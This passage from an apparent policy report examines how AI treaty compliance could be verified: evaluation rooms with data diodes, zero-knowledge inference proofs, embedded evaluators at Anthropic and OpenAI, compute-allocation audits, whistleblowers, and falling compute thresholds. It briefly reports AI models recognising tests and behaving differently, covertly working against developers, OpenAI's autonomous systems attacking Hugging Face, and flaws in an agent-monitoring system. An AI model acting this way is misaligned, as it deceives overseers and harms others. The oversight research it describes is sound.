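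Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The inspected party should be able to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It is uncertain whether anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

### Whose secrets are at risk

A data centre can hold state secrets, such as which military or intelligence agencies use it, and leaking even one may do serious harm. It also holds trade secrets, such as model weights, which interest commercial competitors. They interest rival governments too, because AI adds to national power.

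Checks could also expose users' private data, such as medical questions and legal documents. A leak of one person's conversation hardly matters in Coe and Vaynman's model because it would rarely change the balance of power. But users aren't parties to the agreement, and a check that both governments considered safe could still harm them. Privacy laws and public opposition could block such a check.

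Each kind of secret needs different protection. An operator can move military work out of a building before inspectors arrive, but a check on which model it runs has to involve the weights. For private data, a good rule is that computers do the checking and people read a conversation only if the computers find evidence of a breach.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access, a host may limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or traces of them. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way.

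The convention also protects information after inspectors collect it. The OPCW may request only what it needs, and it classifies confidential material and restricts who can read it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force for five years after they leave. A special commission can settle disputes about leaks, but the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. Vaynman and Volpe trace the limits on inspections to pressure from chemical companies that wanted to protect trade secrets.

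The host has to trust inspectors not to pass on what they see, and the inspectors have to trust that nothing relevant is under the covers. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so these rules have had no real test in the setting negotiators wrote them for. The IAEA's Additional Protocol includes a similar arrangement for nuclear sites.

Managed access would work well for counting chips, since an inspector can read serial numbers while the screens are off. It would work less well for checking what the chips have computed, because the operator would want to cover the records the inspector needs.

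### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear researchers have a similar problem. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to know that the warhead is real, but measurements of its radiation can reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a small computer. The computer might check whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. It then turns on a green or red light to show the result, and the measurements stay in the box.

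The host must trust that the box has no hidden transmitter or memory, while the inspector must trust that the green light reflects the measurement and that the host can't secretly turn it on. Satisfying both is hard because whoever makes the electronics could rig them. Researchers at Princeton University built a barrier around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and it has only a few thousand transistors to examine.

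In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test that needs no electronics in its detectors. The test compares the warhead with a reference that the inspector knows to be real, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object to a set of detectors. The host secretly gives every detector a starting count beforehand, chosen so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total.

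For example, if 300 neutrons pass through a genuine warhead to one detector and 450 to another, the host starts the detectors' counts at 700 and 550. Both counts end at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector's count ends at 1,100.

A dishonest host could choose starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test. A rigged set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference, where it gives the wrong total. Ten rounds, each with fresh detectors, would catch a host who rigs one set every time with 99.9% probability (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Researchers have tried the method on metal blocks, but not on real warheads. Both sides must trust the physics of the detectors,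 and the inspector must trust that the reference is genuine.

### An isolated evaluation room

Warhead researchers have failed to build complex electronics that rival states both trust. Checking an AI model takes far more computing than deciding between a red and a green light, so their failure is a strong objection to any plan to inspect a rival's AI work with one trusted computer.

Cankaya's reply is the secure group of computers inside the operator's data centre, where each side rechecks the sampled records on its own machine. This evaluation room has to let questions in and results out without letting anything else escape:

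1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to check. They travel through a data diode, a device that lets light pass in only one direction. The equipment at the inner end has no laser, so it can't send a reply, and the operator watches the cable for any light going the wrong way.
2. If the computers agree about the operator's records, the verifier's computer sends the result to a gateway that the operator controls.
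3. The gateway turns the light signal into an electrical one and back into light. This removes any message hidden in the brightness or colour of the light. The gateway also changes the timing, which could carry a message too.
4. A glass splitter sends a copy of the final signal back to the verifier's computer, which confirms that the operator hasn't altered the result.

The operator doesn't have to trust the verifier's computer, only the barriers that stop it from sending out secrets. The verifier relies on its own computer, not the operator's. Both have to trust the splitters, diodes and walls. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, with no circuits to sabotage, and inspectors can swap one out and take it to a laboratory.

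A rigged computer can still leak information, but only one bit with each deliberate fault. If the parties tolerated ten faults a year, the verifier could learn about ten bits. That is far too little to reveal the weights of a large model, which take up trillions of bits, but even one bit could reveal a state secret, such as whether the navy uses the site.

Using several computers is a good answer to the objection from warhead research. Nobody has to prove that a rival's chip is free of sabotage, because a false result from one computer would conflict with the result from another. But each side still needs a computer it can trust. Cankaya advises states to distrust any chip they haven't made and assembled at home, and few countries can make fast AI chips. The suggested solution is for a simple, domestically made processor to handle security, for example by checking that both parties have signed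 a program, while faster but less trustworthy chips do most of the calculation. Experts would still need to test a working version by attacking it before rival states could rely on the design.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI work

Cankaya would replace the evaluation room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical. An AI company would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its model. For each reply the verifier wanted to check, the company would then compute a proof that the committed model had produced the reply. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

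These proofs have recently come to require much less computation. In May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reported that a proof took more than 1,000 times as much computation as running the model, and announced a tenfold improvement over the best existing system. In November, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a model with 400 billion weights.

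Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, *Sable* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give figures that show how the main systems differ:

| System | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights | Approximates some of the model's calculations |
| FlashProve | 71–93 times as long as a fast system takes to read the same text | Works with 1,024 tokens of text and a simplified copy of the model |
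| Sable | 40–64 times less than zkLLM for each weight and token, partly because of faster hardware | Doesn't yet hide the weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights | Checks samples, and its default settings tolerate errors in almost half the work |

Proving every reply would take a prohibitive amount of computing, but a verifier needs only a sample. At 80 times the normal computing per reply, proving 3,000 replies would take about as much as producing 240,000 ordinary ones. The large site in Cankaya's example handles 17 billion requests a day, so the proofs would add about 0.0014% to a day's computing. This assumes that the sampled requests are no longer or harder than average. Long documents and extended reasoning could raise the figure considerably.

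Song identifies a more basic problem with FlashProve and similar systems. They prove the work of a copy of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but the model customers use calculates with rounded decimals. The two can give different answers, especially on long texts, and when they do, an honest company can't produce a proof. Song's system instead checks random parts of the original calculation and allows for rounding. Lowering the tolerated share of bad work from 50% to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

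*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, which takes milliseconds. It is faster because it gives up some of the cryptographic guarantees and relies on measurable differences between models. It also reveals some of the model's intermediate values, so it protects trade secrets less well.

Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. The measurements used one 512-token text at a time, whereas a frontier training run processes trillions of tokens.

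With any of these systems, both sides must trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs. The verifier must also know that the committed model is the approved one. The operator must make sure the size and timing of the proofs don't reveal secrets. As with training records, the verifier would still need other checks to look for undeclared work.

Some questions also need evidence from outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, whose properties only a laboratory test can confirm. Checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon may likewise require an expert's judgement. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the model gave certain answers in a test, but not that the expert judged them correctly.

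### Confidential computing and jointly run data centres

A chip's trusted execution environment can also keep data secret from the owner of the machine, by encrypting it in memory. Engineers call this confidential computing. A developer could load its weights and a verifier could load secret test questions, and neither would see the other's data. This adds much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. Song says this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks through signals such as timing. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial supplier that far.

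The two sides could also guard and operate a data centre together, perhaps in a neutral country. It could be a small one used only for checks. Developers would bring their models and records there, and staff from both sides would watch the tests. Both sides would have to trust the host government not to seize the equipment and the staff not to copy data. They would still have to agree on whose chips to use, unless they installed separate computers as in the evaluation room. The main disadvantage for a developer is that its weights have to leave its own building.

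A neutral organisation could run the site instead. Coe and Vaynman note that an outside monitor could in principle see everything and report only whether a state has complied, which would remove the conflict between openness and security. But each state must believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side hasn't infiltrated it. Because the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq, a government would have good reason to ask for technical barriers as well as promises.

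Governments could also do the risky work together at a large shared site. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. For AI, Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources easier to verify than limits on what each country computes at home. Each partner can see what it receives and what happens at the shared site. However, the partners would be sharing their secrets there, and they could still run hidden projects at home. A shared site therefore suits work whose results all the partners want, such as safety research, better than it suits the commercial models on which their companies compete.

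## Inspectors, embedded assessors, audits and whistleblowers

Verification by people can start much sooner than verification by network taps, evaluation rooms or zero-knowledge proofs, which all need more engineering before rival states could rely on them. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, two of their six layers of verification, as relatively simple. In the second half of 2026, some AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

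Until recently, external evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, gives three reasons why that isn't enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can cause harm inside the company before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

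### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October, which Anthropic calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto publication.

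Anthropic argues for the arrangement on the grounds that making some safety information public would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and then publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as possible.

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is an example of this in practice. The study began in August, before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working on the study. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

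Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster.

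METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know what kind of evidence METR saw, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Some of these redactions were probably justified, since a competitor could use a detailed account of algorithmic progress. But a company could give the same reason as Anthropic for withholding almost any good evidence of how fast it is improving its models, and no outsider decides whether a particular redaction is necessary. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full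 version.

Even so, METR found something that outsiders could not have. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

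Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. During the study, METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

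SE Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, since METR later published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. The stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Each has a specific task:

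| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, copies saved during training, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Copies saved during that run, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records |
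| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

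Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes stricter limits. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind that Apollo thinks outside testers most often miss, but it can't publish results about such models.

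A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and can hear complaints about access or redactions. This lets Transluce appeal beyond the company's managers, but not to a regulator. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

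According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but a delay with no fixed limit could become a way to suppress a finding. Goodfire's work is the least like verification, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

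Short visits can still be productive. In July, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### Auditing how a company uses its compute

An embedded assessor usually answers a specific question about a model or a safeguard. An auditor could instead check how a company divides its compute between research, customers and other work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development short of switching off the chips needs such a check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, break it into four steps:

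1. **Log the work.** The company records the chip-hours and type of chip for every job. For research, it also records the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it records the account, the model and whether the output feeds into training.
2. **Classify it.** The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI programs and people then decide which jobs improve capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
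3. **Publish the shares.** This might happen every two weeks. The company also describes its methods, lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimates the error.
4. **Verify them.** An outside auditor tests the logs and the classification.

Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
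| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% |
| Other customer work | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66%. In a second example, the company is deliberately slowing down. It uses 20% of its compute to improve capabilities and 51% to serve customers.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit its loopholes. They estimate that with extra auditing measures, the error would be about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. That figure is for a proposed system and doesn't come from a real audit. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. An auditor could still tell that company from one using 66%, but couldn't enforce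 a cap to within a few percentage points.

According to Lifland, an auditor has to check that the compute they can see was used as reported, and also rule out compute they can't see. A company could, for instance, rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the logs. It could also hide work by labeling it as customer use, because some customers don't let AI companies keep their data, so the log would contain no transcripts for an auditor to read.

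Classifying the research is harder than adding up the chip-hours. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. Goodfire's assessment, for example, covers alignment, which means making a model behave as intended, but also debugging training runs, which may make the resulting models more capable. A broad definition would put some valuable safety research under the cap, while a narrow one would encourage companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

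To discourage relabelling, Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9³⁰). If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description.

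Disclosures can also be false because employees mislabel their work without telling the leadership. Dean and Larsen therefore want disclosures to carry legal liability, perhaps as part of a company's financial reports, so that executives would have a personal reason to check the figures.

Anthropic shares its own measure of compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and says it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such measures. But midway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The greatest weakness of a voluntary audit is that the company can drop a check before the auditor finishes it.

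### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know about things a company left out of its logs. An inspector can interview engineers separately, ask each the same detailed questions, and compare their answers with one another and with the logs. Engineers who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other when asked a question they didn't expect. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well this would work, since it depends on how well people can lie. They add that better lie detectors might help but would be open to abuse.

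Interviews also depend on privacy. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rules guard against rumours and misunderstandings, but they make it hard for an employee to raise a concern without the employer knowing.

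A whistleblower can volunteer information that no inspector thought to ask for, such as an order to mislabel a training run. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some of these people since January 2026:

- **Who:** employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **What they may report:** a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself.
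- **Whom they may tell:** the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

The law bars companies from punishing these employees or using contracts to silence them, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a chip technician who notices an undeclared cluster may fall outside the law's definition and rely on more general protections. The law also doesn't mention foreign governments or international inspectors, so an AI treaty would need to add them.

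Whistleblower protections depend on the government wanting to know about a breach. If the government runs a secret project itself, it can classify the work and prosecute anyone who reveals it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's secret nuclear weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

A treaty could give witnesses a way out of the country. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Many of the scientists still refused to speak without an official or a tape recorder in the room. A formal right to talk does little to help witnesses if the state can still reach their relatives or colleagues.

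The chance that someone reports a breach depends on how many people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If a state picks 20 loyal people who each have a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 2%. AI may make small, loyal teams more practical by taking over work that once needed many engineers. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be more useful against a company that employs thousands than against a small state project.

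### Finding enough inspectors

Inspectors who judge training code need skills that AI companies pay very well for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, so it loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate would have more trouble replacing experienced inspectors, since arms control usually recruits from fields with fewer well-paid private jobs.

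Governments could afford to match the lower end of industry pay. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, a third of what the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. At $3 million each, they would cost $300 million. Many tasks don't need an AI researcher. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and accountants can reconcile records.

A larger salary wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because an inspector's next employer might be the company under inspection. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosing conflicts and observing cooling-off periods. These periods protect inspectors' independence but make the job less attractive to people who hope to return to industry, so an inspectorate would probably have to pay former inspectors until the period ends.

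The work also takes time. METR's study of one question at one company took about six person-months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes every six to 24 months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep retraining and revising their procedures.

### From guest to inspector

An embedded assessor may see more sensitive material than a treaty inspector does, but has much less power to insist on seeing it:

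| | Embedded assessor in 2026 | IAEA or OPCW inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | The company agrees to it | A treaty obliges the state to allow it |
| Scope | The company agrees the questions and can refuse more access | The treaty sets the scope, and inspectors choose what to check within it |
| Staff | The company may screen them | The organisation appoints them, though states can reject individuals |
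| Full findings | Stay with the assessor and the company, or go to its board | Go to an international body that can alert governments |
| Refusal | The assessor may be able to tell the public | Governments can treat it as a breach |

In some ways, AI assessors are more open than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA keeps most of what its inspectors learn about individual sites confidential, while METR publishes its conclusions and says when redactions affect them. But AI assessors lack a body that can see all the evidence and require the company to act on it.

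Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded assessors to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The law requires banks to admit these supervisors, so a bank can't send them away. A law could give AI assessors similar standing by guaranteeing their entry, letting them choose which records to examine and requiring companies to give a regulator the unredacted findings. It would also need to fund the assessors independently and penalise companies that obstruct them. Companies could still remove trade secrets from the published version of the findings.

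For an international agreement, each state would have to extend these rights to inspectors whom the other parties trust. China would have little reason to rely on an American regulator's assurance about an American company, and vice versa. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to make private chemical plants admit OPCW staff. But an international inspector with an employee's access to an AI company could carry away more secrets than one who only counts chips, so governments would probably grant the right of entry first and deeper access later.

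## Universities, open-weight models and small-scale training

A legal right to enter AI companies and large data centres would not help inspectors find out what a doctoral student is doing with eight chips or a hobbyist with a downloaded model. Baker and colleagues exempt small-scale work from their scheme and warn that unrestrained verification could hinder innovation and centralise power. But the exemption covers more each year, because better training methods let a small group of chips do work that once required a large one.

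### Work that checks on data centres miss

University research is the easiest small-scale work to observe. Researchers publish most of their results, and university computing centres record how many chip-hours each user consumes. A government could collect yearly totals with little intrusion. Asking what each job was for would disrupt research much more, because it would expose unpublished ideas and make students wait for permission to run an afternoon's experiment.

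A strict agreement would apply to many universities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing no more than 16 H100 chips together outside monitored sites, so a department with 20 would have to accept monitoring. It would also require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24, so the chip limit would keep unmonitored groups well below the ban.

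Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is much harder to notice. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 chip can do in about three hours. A cloud company can see that somebody rented the chip, but it can't distinguish such a short job from other uses. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can also read the examples, which may include patient records or a firm's private documents. Nobody else can see fine-tuning that users do on their own machines.

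Running a downloaded model leaves even less to observe. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use, but it runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The website that hosts a model can log downloads, but it can't record who receives a copy afterwards. To check what people run at home, a government would have to monitor private computers, and a user could escape this by disconnecting from the internet.

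Ideas for training models with less computing power leave no physical trace. They spread through papers, shared code, conversations and engineers who change jobs. A verifier can read the published ones. Restricting publication would slow their spread but also leave the verifier knowing less about how much computing power a dangerous model now needs.

### Training spread over many small sites

Large training runs usually happen in one place because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for perhaps a few hundred steps before the sites average their changes and continue. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that eight groups of chips using their method, DiLoCo, matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

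The startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1,700 times fewer than 10^26. In 2025 the company used scattered machines to improve a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out because many of the machines only generate attempts and send back text. These projects proved that training over the ordinary internet works, but they were too small to show that volunteers could build a frontier model this way.

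A state would have more resources. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Internet providers could look for the exchanges of model weights between training sites. For a model with 400 billion weights at one byte each, an exchange is 400 GB, which takes about five minutes on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Exchanges repeated every few hours would resemble a company's file backups. Encryption would hide the contents, and reporting every large transfer would reveal a great deal about innocent businesses.

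For known sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connection instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external link only fast enough for text. If that link carried one megabyte a second, the same exchange would take more than four and a half days. This needs no access to the operator's code or data, which makes it one of the less intrusive checks. However, developers might compress the exchanges, and the restriction can't be applied to sites that inspectors haven't found.

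### How a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold catches a capability only while that capability still takes a lot of computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the requirement falls. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

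Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years. The result depends heavily on g. Ho and colleagues found a range from 1 (no gain) to 50, and a central estimate of 9 when they looked at the models with the best algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an older study of image recognition, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

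| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 50 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^20 |

In three years, at the central estimate, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips for nine and a half months would need 46 chips for the same time. Those 46 chips would fit in part of a shipping container and cost roughly $1.4 million, based on Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

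Small developers may not get the full sixfold gain. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret. However, the gain could also be larger than estimated, because Ho and colleagues left out models trained with the help of stronger ones, a common way for small developers to reduce the computing they need. Sixfold is a reasonable planning figure, but no treaty should depend on it being exact.

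### The thresholds in current law

The European Union and California have written quite different numbers into their rules:

| Rule | Operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Document the model, summarise its training data and follow copyright law |
| EU, model with systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
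| California, frontier model | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents |

The EU's lower figure is only a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, while its higher figure creates a presumption that a developer can contest. California's SB 53 puts further duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

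If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would need fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months, and fewer than 10^23 in just under four years.

California's threshold already misses some leading models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a December post by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. By the same arithmetic, this would gain about 15 months.

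*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips might soon be enough for a dangerous model. A reply pointed out that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. The argument depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities take, and Anthropic hasn't published that figure for each model.

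Regulators also have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models may have to rise as companies build larger ones, while one meant to catch a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, has to fall as training gets cheaper. California's legislature chose to target the most advanced models, but it acknowledged in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

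Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it, and can designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year from 2027, with advice from academics and the open-source community, but can only recommend changes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of which companies the law should cover as one of the choices still open.

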